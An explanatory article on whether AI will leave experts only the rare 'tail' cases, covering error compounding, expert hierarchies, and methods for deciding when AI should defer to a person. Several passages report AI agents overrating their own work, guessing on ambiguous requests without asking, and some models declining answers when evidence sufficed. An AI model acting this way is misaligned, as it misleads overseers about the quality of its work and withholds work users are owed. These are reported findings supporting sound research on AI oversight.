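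Larger projects also involve many files that have to agree with each other. The bathroom client supplied a scanned plan and eleven other files, and wanted a measured floor plan, several furniture layouts and finished pictures. If the agent misreads one wall on the scan, the mistake carries over into the floor plan, the layouts and the pictures. These projects also have no fixed answer that a program can check, as it can with a mathematics problem. For example, there is no answer key for whether a chart makes its point or an experiment is worth running.

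An agent's success rate also depends on the standard for accepting its work. Suppose a client has ten requirements and an agent meets each of them 90% of the time. A grader who awards partial credit would give the agent an average score of 90%. But if the failures are unrelated, the agent would meet all ten requirements on only about 35% of projects, which is the rate that matters to a client who needs all of them met.

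### From average scores to dependable work

An average score also doesn't show whether a model would get the same question right again. A lawyer who tests a tool once on twenty sample leases learns only how it does on a single try. Over a year of use, the lawyer needs it to be right every time the same kind of clause comes up, even when leases vary slightly in wording and layout.

METR, a research group that tests AI agents mainly on software tasks, times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts this length at 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR's estimate for the same model at 80% success was 27 minutes. By early 2026, the most advanced model could do tasks that take skilled people about 1 hour and 10 minutes with 80% success.

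The large gap between the two figures follows from the shape of the curve that METR fits to its results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, then

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.58. On that curve, 95% success would require tasks of about two minutes. That is a rough extrapolation, but it shows how much a demand for reliability can shrink the range of work a model can take on.

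Current models do much better than Opus 4.5, though METR has trouble measuring by how much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. A model that solves nearly all of them could have a limit of two days or two months, and the test couldn't show which. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' abilities in AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's estimates in hours also don't apply to other professions, since success on the freelance projects didn't depend on their length.

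### How small errors add up

If an AI gets each step of a job right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Suppose software reads the lawyer's 190 ordinary leases, each with 50 clauses, and gets 99% of the clauses right. About 75 of its reviews will contain at least one mistake, and if nothing shows which ones, the lawyer has to check all 190. At 99.9%, only about nine reviews would contain a mistake. That gain of 0.9 percentage points could therefore change the lawyer's job far more than the nine-point gain from 90% to 99%.

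The formula underestimates AI if the AI can find and repair its own mistakes. An agent that catches nine out of ten mistakes would move from the 99% row to the 99.9% row. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index works this way, and the Center for AI Safety found that it improved results. But the Center also found that agents overrate their own work, and a model that prefers its own output to something better won't catch nine out of ten mistakes.

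Errors may also cluster. Suppose the software reads nine leases in ten perfectly and gets only 90% of the clauses right in the tenth. It still averages 99% per clause, but 90% of the reviews are now faultless instead of 61%, a difference that the average score doesn't show. The forecast about routine work and tail cases assumes that mistakes cluster in roughly this way, in a few strange leases.

### Which tasks count as done

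AI can already do a task if an employer can hand it over and check the result no more closely than a competent colleague's. Making basic charts comes close to this standard. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Solving mathematical problems with a definite answer meets the standard, at least when someone else has posed the problem and can check the solution.

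AI can do part of the work on many reports, spreadsheets and presentations. With a complete brief, it now often produces a version that experts like at least as much as a colleague's. The work goes faster, but a person still has to write the brief and read the result. Much coding is similar, though programmers can run tests that catch some of the mistakes, and lawyers can't test a contract this way.

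AI can't yet plan research, interpret unexpected results, design something to a client's taste, or complete most freelance commissions in 3D design, video or sound. All of these scores are rising quickly, and a year ago this list would have been much longer.

Few of the failures came from tail cases. Researchers routinely choose sensible limits for experiments and leave things out of charts. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 failed at these common kinds of task but handled difficult code and mathematics well. So far, that fits a split by type of task better than a split between routine and unusual cases. However, none of these tests sorts its tasks by how unusual they are, so they don't measure how much worse AI would do on a lease unlike any it had seen before.

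## What makes a case a tail case?

Professional work is hard to sort by how unusual it is. Professionals pass cases to experts for at least six reasons, and rarity is only one of them.

### Six reasons to call an expert

Some cases are merely rare. A family doctor may see one patient with acute porphyria in a career. The disease causes severe stomach pain, as do many other conditions, but doctors have known about it for more than a century and a urine test can detect it. The family doctor needs help only because they have little experience with the disease.

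Nobody has experience with a new kind of case. The doctors who treated the first COVID-19 patients in late 2019 had no textbook on the disease and no specialist who had seen it before. A year later, hospitals around the world were treating it with standard protocols.

Sometimes the rule is clear but the facts are ambiguous. Many American home insurance policies cover wind damage but exclude flooding. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, insurance adjusters had to decide whether wind or water had destroyed houses when only the foundations were left. Rules can also conflict, even when the facts are clear. An American court may order a French company to hand over documents that French law forbids it to send abroad. The company's lawyer can read both rules correctly and still not know what the company should do.

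High stakes can also justify an expert. A hospital pharmacist may check chemotherapy doses many times a day, often using a simple formula based on the patient's height and weight. The calculation can be codified, but a misplaced decimal point can kill the patient. Some answers also can't be checked quickly. An actuary who values a pension scheme has to estimate how long its members will live, and it takes decades to find out whether the estimate was right.

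Rarity and serious consequences often don't occur together. Chemotherapy doses and pension valuations are common work with serious consequences. An accountant may convert a payment from Mongolian tögrög only once, but the task is trivial because anyone can look up the exchange rate. A tail case has to be both infrequent and unsafe to leave to the usual method, so neither the currency conversion nor an ordinary chemotherapy dose is one. The hospital still wants a pharmacist to check the dose, however, so experts have work outside the tail that the forecast about routine work and tail cases omits.

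The stakes of a case determine how reliable a method must be to be used without an expert's check. Suppose the check costs c and catches every mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs L. The check is worth making when the chance of a mistake is above c/L. If the check costs $200 and a mistake costs $2,000, that threshold is one in ten. If a mistake costs $2 million, it is one in 10,000.

The reasons also differ in how well they protect expert work from AI, and rarity may protect it least. A family doctor rarely sees porphyria, but a language model's training data can include far more descriptions of it from the medical literature than the doctor will ever read. When a disease is new, both the doctor and the model have little to learn from. With an ambiguous insurance claim, somebody may have to visit the site to get the missing information.

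### Why firms pass exceptions upwards

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) gives the standard economic explanation of this division of labour. Workers meet some problems much more often than others. Learning to solve a problem takes time, and so does asking someone who already knows the answer. Front-line workers therefore learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists.

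Experts specialise in exceptions because one person's learning can serve many people who rarely need it. Suppose a type of problem takes ten hours to learn, and an expert needs half an hour to answer a question about it. A firm has fifty workers, and each meets the problem once a year. Teaching all of them would take 500 hours, while having one expert learn it and answer everyone's questions would take 10 + (50 × 0.5) = 35 hours. But if each worker met the problem 250 times a year, the questions alone would take 6,250 hours, far more than the 500 needed to teach everyone.

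The number of workers an expert can support depends on how often they ask for help. If workers solve a share z of their problems alone, and each question takes the expert a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a job, then one expert can support

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z)) workers.

If answering a question takes an expert a tenth of the time a job takes, one expert can support 100 workers who solve 90% of problems alone, or 200 who solve 95% alone.

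Garicano's explanation depends on how difficult it is to match problems to people who can solve them. If clients could tell in advance which problems were hard, they could take those straight to the expert. Usually, though, a worker discovers that a problem is beyond them only after starting on it.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes a 1924 description of this arrangement by Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." More systematic support comes from *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, in which Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), who both helped develop the theory, reviewed the early empirical research and concluded that it confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

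For simplicity, the theory ranks problems on a single scale, from common or easy to exceptional or hard. The chemotherapy dose doesn't fit that scale, because it is common and easy but still goes to a second person.

### When the worker or the expert is an AI

Ide and Talamàs add AI to this kind of hierarchy. Each person in their model has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve alone. AI agents all have the same level, and firms can run a great many of them at once. They assume that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time, but that there is still more work than people and AI can do together.

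The effect of autonomous AI, which can take on whole jobs as well as answer questions, depends on how its knowledge compares with people's. When AI has about as much knowledge as front-line workers had before it arrived, people move from routine work into solving harder problems, as is commonly forecast. The most knowledgeable experts gain because AI gives them a cheap workforce. But those experts now spend their time on problems AI can't solve, so the remaining front-line workers have to get help from less knowledgeable people and become less productive. If AI's knowledge is low enough, the least knowledgeable workers also earn less.

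When AI knows as much as some of the experts did, the less knowledgeable experts go back to routine work instead, because AI answers questions cheaply. Better AI therefore pushes some people out of the tail, which contradicts the forecast. People whose knowledge matches the AI's always lose, while the least knowledgeable workers gain from the cheap help and the top experts still gain from having AI do routine work for them.

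Suppose AI agents can solve 80% of problems, and answering an agent's question takes an expert half as long as doing a job. One expert can then supervise 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10 agents. If the expert can solve 95% of problems, the agents complete 95% of their jobs instead of 80%. Counting each completed job as worth 1, the expert earns the difference, 10 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 1.5, compared with 0.95 when working alone.

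AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. Ide and Talamàs cite a customer-support centre where an AI assistant made less-skilled staff much more productive but hardly affected experienced staff. Top experts earn less than they would with autonomous AI, because AI no longer does routine work for them and may compete with them as an adviser. A law that allowed AI only to advise would therefore reduce inequality, but it would also reduce total output.

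These results assume there is always more work to do. If computing power becomes so plentiful that work runs out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the only people who keep their jobs are experts who can solve the problems the AI can't. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs consider an AI that lacks one human ability. Everyone then specialises in supplying that ability, and nobody becomes unemployed. So the number of people who can find work on tail cases depends partly on whether those cases require rare expertise or an ability most people have.

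This model also makes the simplifying assumption that an AI agent asks for help whenever it can't solve a problem. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and that people can check its work only within their own expertise. In that paper's model, a firm that automates front-line work hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who can catch mistakes without sending everything to a senior expert. A firm that uses AI to augment front-line workers can hire less knowledgeable ones. AI can therefore raise or lower the skill a junior job requires, depending on how the firm uses it.

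### A small share of cases can take most of the time

Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases, of which 950 take 10 minutes each and 50 take four hours each. The short cases take about 158 hours in total and the long ones take 200, so 5% of the cases take up 56% of the time. An AI that handled every short case perfectly, without anyone checking its work, would settle 95% of the cases but save only 44% of the hours.

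More generally, if tail cases are a share p of all cases and each takes k times as long as a routine case, their share of working time is

pk / (pk + 1 − p).

When p is 5%, tail cases fill half the working time if each takes 19 times as long as a routine case. In the office above, each takes 24 times as long. If 1% of cases were in the tail, tail cases would have to take 99 times as long as routine ones to fill half the time.

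Healthcare spending in the United States is similarly concentrated. In the federal government's Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, the most expensive 5% of people account for about half of all spending. The survey shows how unevenly a workload can fall, but it doesn't measure how much of medicine is expert work on tail cases. It tracks money rather than doctors' hours, and many expensive patients have common diseases that call for well-known treatments.

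AI could also save experts time on tail cases. If an assistant halved the time experts spent on the 50 long cases, by finding documents and preparing drafts, it would save 100 hours, almost two-thirds of what automating all 950 short cases would save. A firm could therefore reduce its need for experts considerably while experts still decided every tail case.

### Can experts' judgement be broken into parts?

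Sociologists have long argued that professions depend on work that nobody can reduce to technique. In a 1970 essay on French hospital medicine, Haroun Jamous and Bernard Peloille described occupations by their ratio of indeterminacy to technicality. Technicality is the part of the work that people can learn and teach as rules, and indeterminacy is the rest, which practitioners attribute to their talent or experience. Professions have a high ratio, and established members have a reason to keep it high, because outsiders can't easily copy or judge a skill that nobody has written down. Professionals' statements about how much of their work needs judgement are therefore weak evidence.

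Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Inference is the reasoning a professional does when the diagnosis doesn't lead to an obvious treatment. A profession that needs too little inference can lose its work to competitors who follow the routine, while one that relies on inference too heavily has trouble convincing the public that its methods work. Abbott's account suggests that a profession left with only its strangest cases might be in a weak position, because it would have few ordinary successes to show.

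Donald Schön focused on an earlier step, deciding what the problem is. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he observed that engineers have techniques for building a road, but that choosing which road to build involves a confusing mixture of geography, money and politics. All projects, not just the unusual ones, need someone to decide what they are for, so Schön's argument supports a split by task more than a split by case. It also fits the results at Epoch AI, where models did worst when they had to decide what mattered.

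Richard and Daniel Susskind argue in *The Future of the Professions* (2015) that professional work looks irreducible mainly because people treat it as a single block, and that much of it is routine once divided into smaller tasks. They also think it's a mistake to ask whether a machine can exercise judgement, because clients need a professional's judgement to deal with uncertainty, and a system with enough data may reduce that uncertainty without reasoning as a professional does.

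AI that learns from examples has strengthened the Susskinds' case. Jamous and Peloille could assume that machines couldn't do work that couldn't be reduced to rules, but that is no longer true. Still, the Susskinds' argument shows only that work can be divided, not that dividing it takes little effort. Someone has to choose the parts, brief whoever does them and put the results back together.

### Do people and AI find the same cases hard?

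The forecast also assumes that the cases people find hard are the ones AI will get wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that cast early doubt on this. The researchers gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group one of two assignments of similar complexity. Some worked without AI, and others could use GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

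One assignment was to develop and market a new shoe, through 18 short tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The other was a brand strategy case that, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), required consultants to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial clue. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received guidance on how to use it.

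Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when those recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have preferred the AI-assisted ones, although fewer of those were right.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier". Their experiment shows that two assignments can seem equally hard to people and still fall on opposite sides of it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers had tested the brand case to make sure GPT-4 would do poorly on it, and it was the only case of its kind. The results are also weak evidence about today's much more capable models.

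More recent studies compare many more questions, though none uses full professional cases. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates how hard questions are for language models from the models' right and wrong answers, then compares these estimates with human measures of difficulty. In most of the datasets, the two have little or no positive correlation. Questions that experts labelled easy, medium or hard were spread almost evenly across the levels of difficulty for models.

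*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) finds something similar in a review of research on AI marking of short answers. How closely human markers agreed on an item did not predict how closely a model's marks would match theirs. This is weaker evidence about difficulty, because human markers may disagree over a vague marking scheme even when the answers are easy to understand.

Other results suggest some overlap. *HUME* (2025) compares people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language, and finds a moderate rank correlation of 0.52 between their scores. But this compares whole tasks, and to split work by case, a firm needs to know which cases within a task the AI will get wrong. The weak correlations on individual questions are more relevant.

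*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, compares how people and models did on individual puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Even so, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that went unsolved in all three human attempts.

The more the cases that are hard for AI overlap with those that are hard for people, the more of the AI's mistakes experts will catch. Suppose 50 of an office's 1,000 cases are hard for people, and AI gets 50 cases wrong. If these are the same 50, sending the hard-looking cases to experts catches every mistake. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, only two or three of the AI's mistakes will be among the 50 cases the experts see. The other 47 or 48 will be among cases that any junior employee could have settled, and nobody will check them. A firm therefore can't rely on its old rules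 for referring cases to senior staff, and needs a way to detect where the AI is likely to fail.

### The tail moves as models improve

Even a correct list of the cases AI can't handle soon goes out of date. On the 43 Dutch puzzles that people failed to solve, Aya Expanse 32B, an older model, scored 17.8%, about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's score. This kind of progress can lower the pay of experts who are valued for solving problems that AI can't. In the example based on Ide and Talamàs's model, the expert who can solve 95% of problems earns 1.5 when AI can solve 80%. Once AI can also solve 95%, the expert is interchangeable with an AI agent and earns 0.95.

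But demand for experts may rise before it falls. In Xu and colleagues' model, the number of front-line workers per expert first shrinks as AI improves and later grows. For example, when AI assists front-line workers, firms can hire people who know less, who at first refer more problems to experts. As AI improves further, these workers need less help from experts. A firm that saw its senior staff getting busier could wrongly conclude that their work was safe.

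New laws, products and diseases also add cases to the tail, but these cases don't have to stay there. COVID-19 left the tail within about a year, once doctors had treated enough patients to know what worked, and a conflict between two rules can become routine after a court decides which one prevails. If AI learns from fresh examples faster than people do, new cases will leave the tail sooner than they used to.

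High-stakes work can move to AI once the AI's error rate is low enough, provided someone can measure it. A hospital can compare thousands of the software's chemotherapy doses with a pharmacist's calculations and find out within weeks how often the software is wrong. Pension valuations will be harder to hand over. An actuary can test a model on past deaths, but can't use those records to determine how a drug not yet invented will change life expectancy.

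## Can an AI system tell which cases to pass to an expert?

An AI system that divides work by case has to decide which cases to hand to a person. Engineers call this handoff *deferral*. The share of cases the system decides without deferring is its *coverage*. The research goes back to 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two main reasons for a system to decline a case. The case may be ambiguous, so that even a well-trained system can't settle it from the information it has, or it may be novel, meaning too different from the system's training examples. For example, a repair clause that two lawyers would read differently is ambiguous, and a lease for a shop in a virtual world is novel.

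### Fixed rules and confidence thresholds

The simplest method is to send whole categories of case to an expert. A retail chain could send its lawyer every lease that has amendments, runs for more than 25 years or comes from a family trust. Anyone can see why such a rule sent a case to the lawyer, and it works with any software. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) tested a related arrangement in content moderation, where AI made some of the decisions itself instead of advising people on each one. But fixed rules catch only what somebody thought of in advance, and people often misjudge which cases AI will handle poorly.

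Another method uses the system's confidence in its own answer. As with any check, an expert's review is worth its cost c when the chance of a mistake is above c/L, where L is the cost of a mistake. If p is the probability that the system's answer is right, the cheapest policy is therefore to defer when

p ≤ 1 − c/L.

Under Chow's rule, an AI system passes a case to an expert when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of a review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review costs a fifth as much as a mistake, so the system should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. It would answer at both 88% and 96% confidence.

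Suppose software reviews 1,000 leases, and the company ranks them by the software's confidence.

| Leases, most confident first | Mistakes | Coverage if the software stops here | Error rate among decided leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |
| Next 300 | 15 | 90% | 2.3% |
| Last 100 | 30 | 100% | 5.1% |

A graph of the last two columns is a *risk–coverage curve*. If a review costs $50 and a mistake costs $500, the threshold is 90%, and only the last 100 leases should go to the lawyer. If a mistake costs $2,000, the threshold is 97.5%, and the middle 300 should go too, because 5% of those are wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that a company can move along the curve by changing the threshold, without retraining the model. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 5.1%, and deferral wouldn't make the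 remaining decisions more accurate.

Chow's rule works only if the system's confidence is well *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Nine out of ten answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. But calibration isn't enough, because software that is right on 950 of 1,000 leases and reports 95% confidence for each one is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't help anyone find the 50 mistakes.

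### Are language models calibrated?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 language models to give a probability with each answer to 200 multiple-choice questions. They graded the results by the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A person who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

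Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, largely because it gave wrong answers with high confidence. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same generation. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. The questions were also far from professional work, and one asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.

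Researchers can also read a model's confidence from the probabilities it calculates internally. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's internal confidence, once rescaled, closely predicted how often it was wrong. It also predicted when the model would decline to answer. At 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or decline. Under Chow's rule, a 77% threshold is right only if a mistake is about four times as bad as a deferral. A hospital would need a much higher threshold for chemotherapy doses, so it can't let the model set the threshold.

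### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's confidence into a statistical guarantee without assuming that the confidence is calibrated. Suppose software labels repair clauses by whether the tenant, the landlord or both pay. Lawyers first label 99 past clauses. The company then gives each clause a score, which is 1 minus the probability the software assigned to the correct label, so a high score means the software did badly. For a 95% guarantee, the company takes the 95th-smallest score. In general, with n past cases and an allowed error rate α, it takes the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

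Suppose that score is 0.7. For each new clause, the software lists every label it gives a probability of at least 0.3. If it gives "tenant pays" a probability of 0.9, that is the only label on the list, and the software can decide the case. If it gives "tenant pays" 0.5 and "shared" 0.4, the list has two labels and the clause goes to the lawyer.

The method guarantees that the correct label will be on the list at least 95% of the time, on average, if new clauses come from the same mix as the old ones. It doesn't guarantee 95% for each kind of clause. If 5% of clauses are tail cases, the list could omit the correct label for every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases the software decides alone, which are those with a single label on the list. Of 1,000 lists, 50 may lack the correct label. If 600 lists have a single label and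 include all 50 failures, the software gets 8.3% of its own decisions wrong.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a related method that does limit the error rate among released answers. One AI answers a question and another scores the answer, sending it back for revision if the score is too low. Experts grade a sample of the answers that pass. A statistical test then determines the passing score and the number of attempts allowed.

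Such a guarantee requires experts to grade many answers. If the true error rate is α, the chance that n graded answers contain no mistakes is (1 − α)^n. A company that wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% needs at least 59 graded answers without a mistake. For an error rate below 1%, it needs 299, and for 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Comparing several possible thresholds at once requires even more graded answers.

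Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%. As experts graded more answers, the share of questions the AI could answer alone rose from 2.5% to about 24%, and about 1.2% of its released answers were wrong. Experts still had to answer the other three-quarters of the questions. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions. The guarantee holds only if the mix of questions and the AI stay the same, so a firm that switches to a new model needs its experts to grade answers again.

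### Unfamiliar inputs and repeated answers

A system can also look for inputs unlike its training data. It scores how unusual each input is and rejects those above a threshold (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that many detectors measure whether an input produces unusual internal features or low confidence, rather than whether the input is new. A model trained only to identify who pays for repairs under a lease may process a new kind of clause exactly like an old one, because its training never required it to distinguish them. The detector may also flag an ordinary lease because its layout is unusual.

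Language models choose their words partly at random, so another check is to ask the same question several times and pass the case to an expert if the answers differ. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors this check misses. For each wrong answer, they had the model answer the question 15 more times. If all 15 answers meant the same as the original, they called the error self-consistent.

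Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, a detector based on disagreement scored 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. That failure follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors show no disagreement. The drop from 0.82 to 0.63 for a detector based on the model's own word probabilities is more worrying. In larger models, errors that varied became much rarer, but self-consistent errors did not.

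Tan and colleagues found that a second model can help. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Both models are much weaker than today's, so current rates may be very different, but using a checker from another model family is still sensible advice.

### Why confident errors on novel cases are hardest to catch

Suppose a lease uses a price index to set next year's rent, and the statistical office stops publishing that index. The rent clause looks like thousands of others, so the software detects nothing unusual in the text. It reports high confidence and gives the same answer every time. A second model trained on the same old leases also gives that answer. No fixed rule sends the lease to an expert, because nobody expected the index to end.

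All these methods rely on past cases or on the models' own output, and neither contains information about the change. An ambiguous clause is easier to catch because similar clauses in the training data had different answers, which lowers the model's confidence. Grading a sample of the software's work probably won't reveal the index problem either. If such a case comes up once in 10,000 leases, a sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including one. A lawyer who hears about the index in the news could add a fixed rule to catch the affected leases, but the software can't write that rule from the leases alone.

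### Taking the expert's ability into account

Chow's rule assumes that experts are always right. In *learning to defer*, the system also estimates how likely the expert is to get the case right. If that probability is e, deferring costs c + (1 − e) × L, and the system should defer when

e − p > c/L.

Suppose a mistake costs 20 times as much as a review, so c/L is 0.05. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right and the expert has a 95% chance, the expert should decide. If the expert's chance is only 88%, the AI should decide. The AI's low confidence is therefore not enough reason to pass the expert a case that is nearly as hard for the expert.

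*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits early work on this method to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Google DeepMind's CoDoC, published in 2023, applied a similar idea to medical images, including mammograms. It used past records of the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis to learn when the clinician was more reliable. These systems chose among a few fixed answers, so they help explain the method but provide little evidence of how well current AI agents defer.

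Learning to defer requires records of what experts decided, and it usually assumes that the experts and the mix of cases will stay the same, as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the need for data by modelling each expert from a handful of decisions. But a handful of decisions on ordinary cases can't show how good an expert is on tail cases.

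Handing over the whole case may also be the wrong choice. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a machine has a patient's vital signs, while a doctor can learn the patient's medical history by talking to them. If the diagnosis depends on the combination of the two, each alone may do no better than chance, and no way of dividing the patients between them will help. The machine would do better to ask the doctor for the history and then decide.

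### How many tail cases get through?

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are tail cases, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Experts then see 140 cases, of which 45 are tail cases and 95, or about two-thirds, are false alarms. The detector misses the other five tail cases.

If only ten of the 1,000 cases are tail cases, the same detector sends experts nine tail cases and 99 routine ones. There are 80% fewer tail cases, but the experts' workload falls by less than a quarter, from 140 cases to 108. Only one in twelve of those 108 cases needs an expert. If there is one tail case in 1,000, the detector sends experts about 101 cases, with a 90% chance that the tail case is among them.

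In the original example with 50 tail cases, suppose a review costs $100, experts always decide correctly and every missed tail case leads to a mistake. The company could make the detector more sensitive, so that it catches 98% of tail cases but wrongly flags 40% of routine ones.

| Policy | Cases experts see | Tail cases missed | Total cost if a miss costs $5,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $50,000 |
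|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 50 | $250,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Original detector | 140 | 5 | $39,000 | $264,000 |
| More sensitive detector | 429 | 1 | $47,900 | $92,900 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The original detector is the cheapest option when a miss costs $5,000. At $50,000, the more sensitive detector is cheapest, and the original costs more than twice as much as reviewing everything. Higher stakes can therefore triple the experts' workload even when the cases are no harder.

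The detector's accuracy in this example is also optimistic. A detector that catches 90% of tail cases with 10% false alarms would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.90. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) tested its method for spotting a language model's wrong answers on six sets of questions and reported AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.83. Most of the older methods it tested did worse.

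### Do AI agents ask for help?

An agent working on a long task has to notice a problem partway through, stop and ask for help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. They built three to five gaps into each task, in the form of missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, but nothing defined "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps.

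Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. The agents solved most tasks when fully informed, so the drop came mostly from failing to ask the right questions.

Agents have improved quickly since then. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 now leads with 79.67, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.33. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33 and GPT-5.4 has 9.67. Trinh and colleagues had already found that training could improve this skill, and that a model trained on one kind of task also improved on the other.

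An agent's success also depends on its instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents and found that they rarely asked questions by default. Telling OpenAI's Codex that it had to ask or it would fail raised its success rate from 7% to 53%. The best instructions found for Anthropic's Claude Code raised its rate only from 3% to 15%. So a firm can't assume that instructions that work for one agent will work for another.

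Success rates can also include lucky guesses by agents that should have asked for clarification. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which agents had picked the right item on a website after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request. An employer who looked only at the results would have counted these guesses as good work.

Newer models don't always ask for clarification more often. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) used a task about placing pieces according to another person's instructions. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns with images, and the newer GPT-5.5 asked in 6.2%. Fewer questions could be an improvement if the newer model understood more of the instructions. But models also decline to answer at the wrong times. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence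 from different media. People declined to answer about 98% of the most conflicting cases, while no model declined more than 82%. The models also declined too often when there was enough evidence.

HiL-Bench also shows why cases are hard to sort before work begins. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. An office that sorted cases by reading the initial request would miss most problems of this kind.

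### Do experts correct the AI's mistakes?

Passing a case to an expert helps only if the expert handles it well. If the experts in the detector example decide 80% of their 45 tail cases correctly, they get nine wrong, in addition to the five the detector missed.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, because people have less reason to stay alert.

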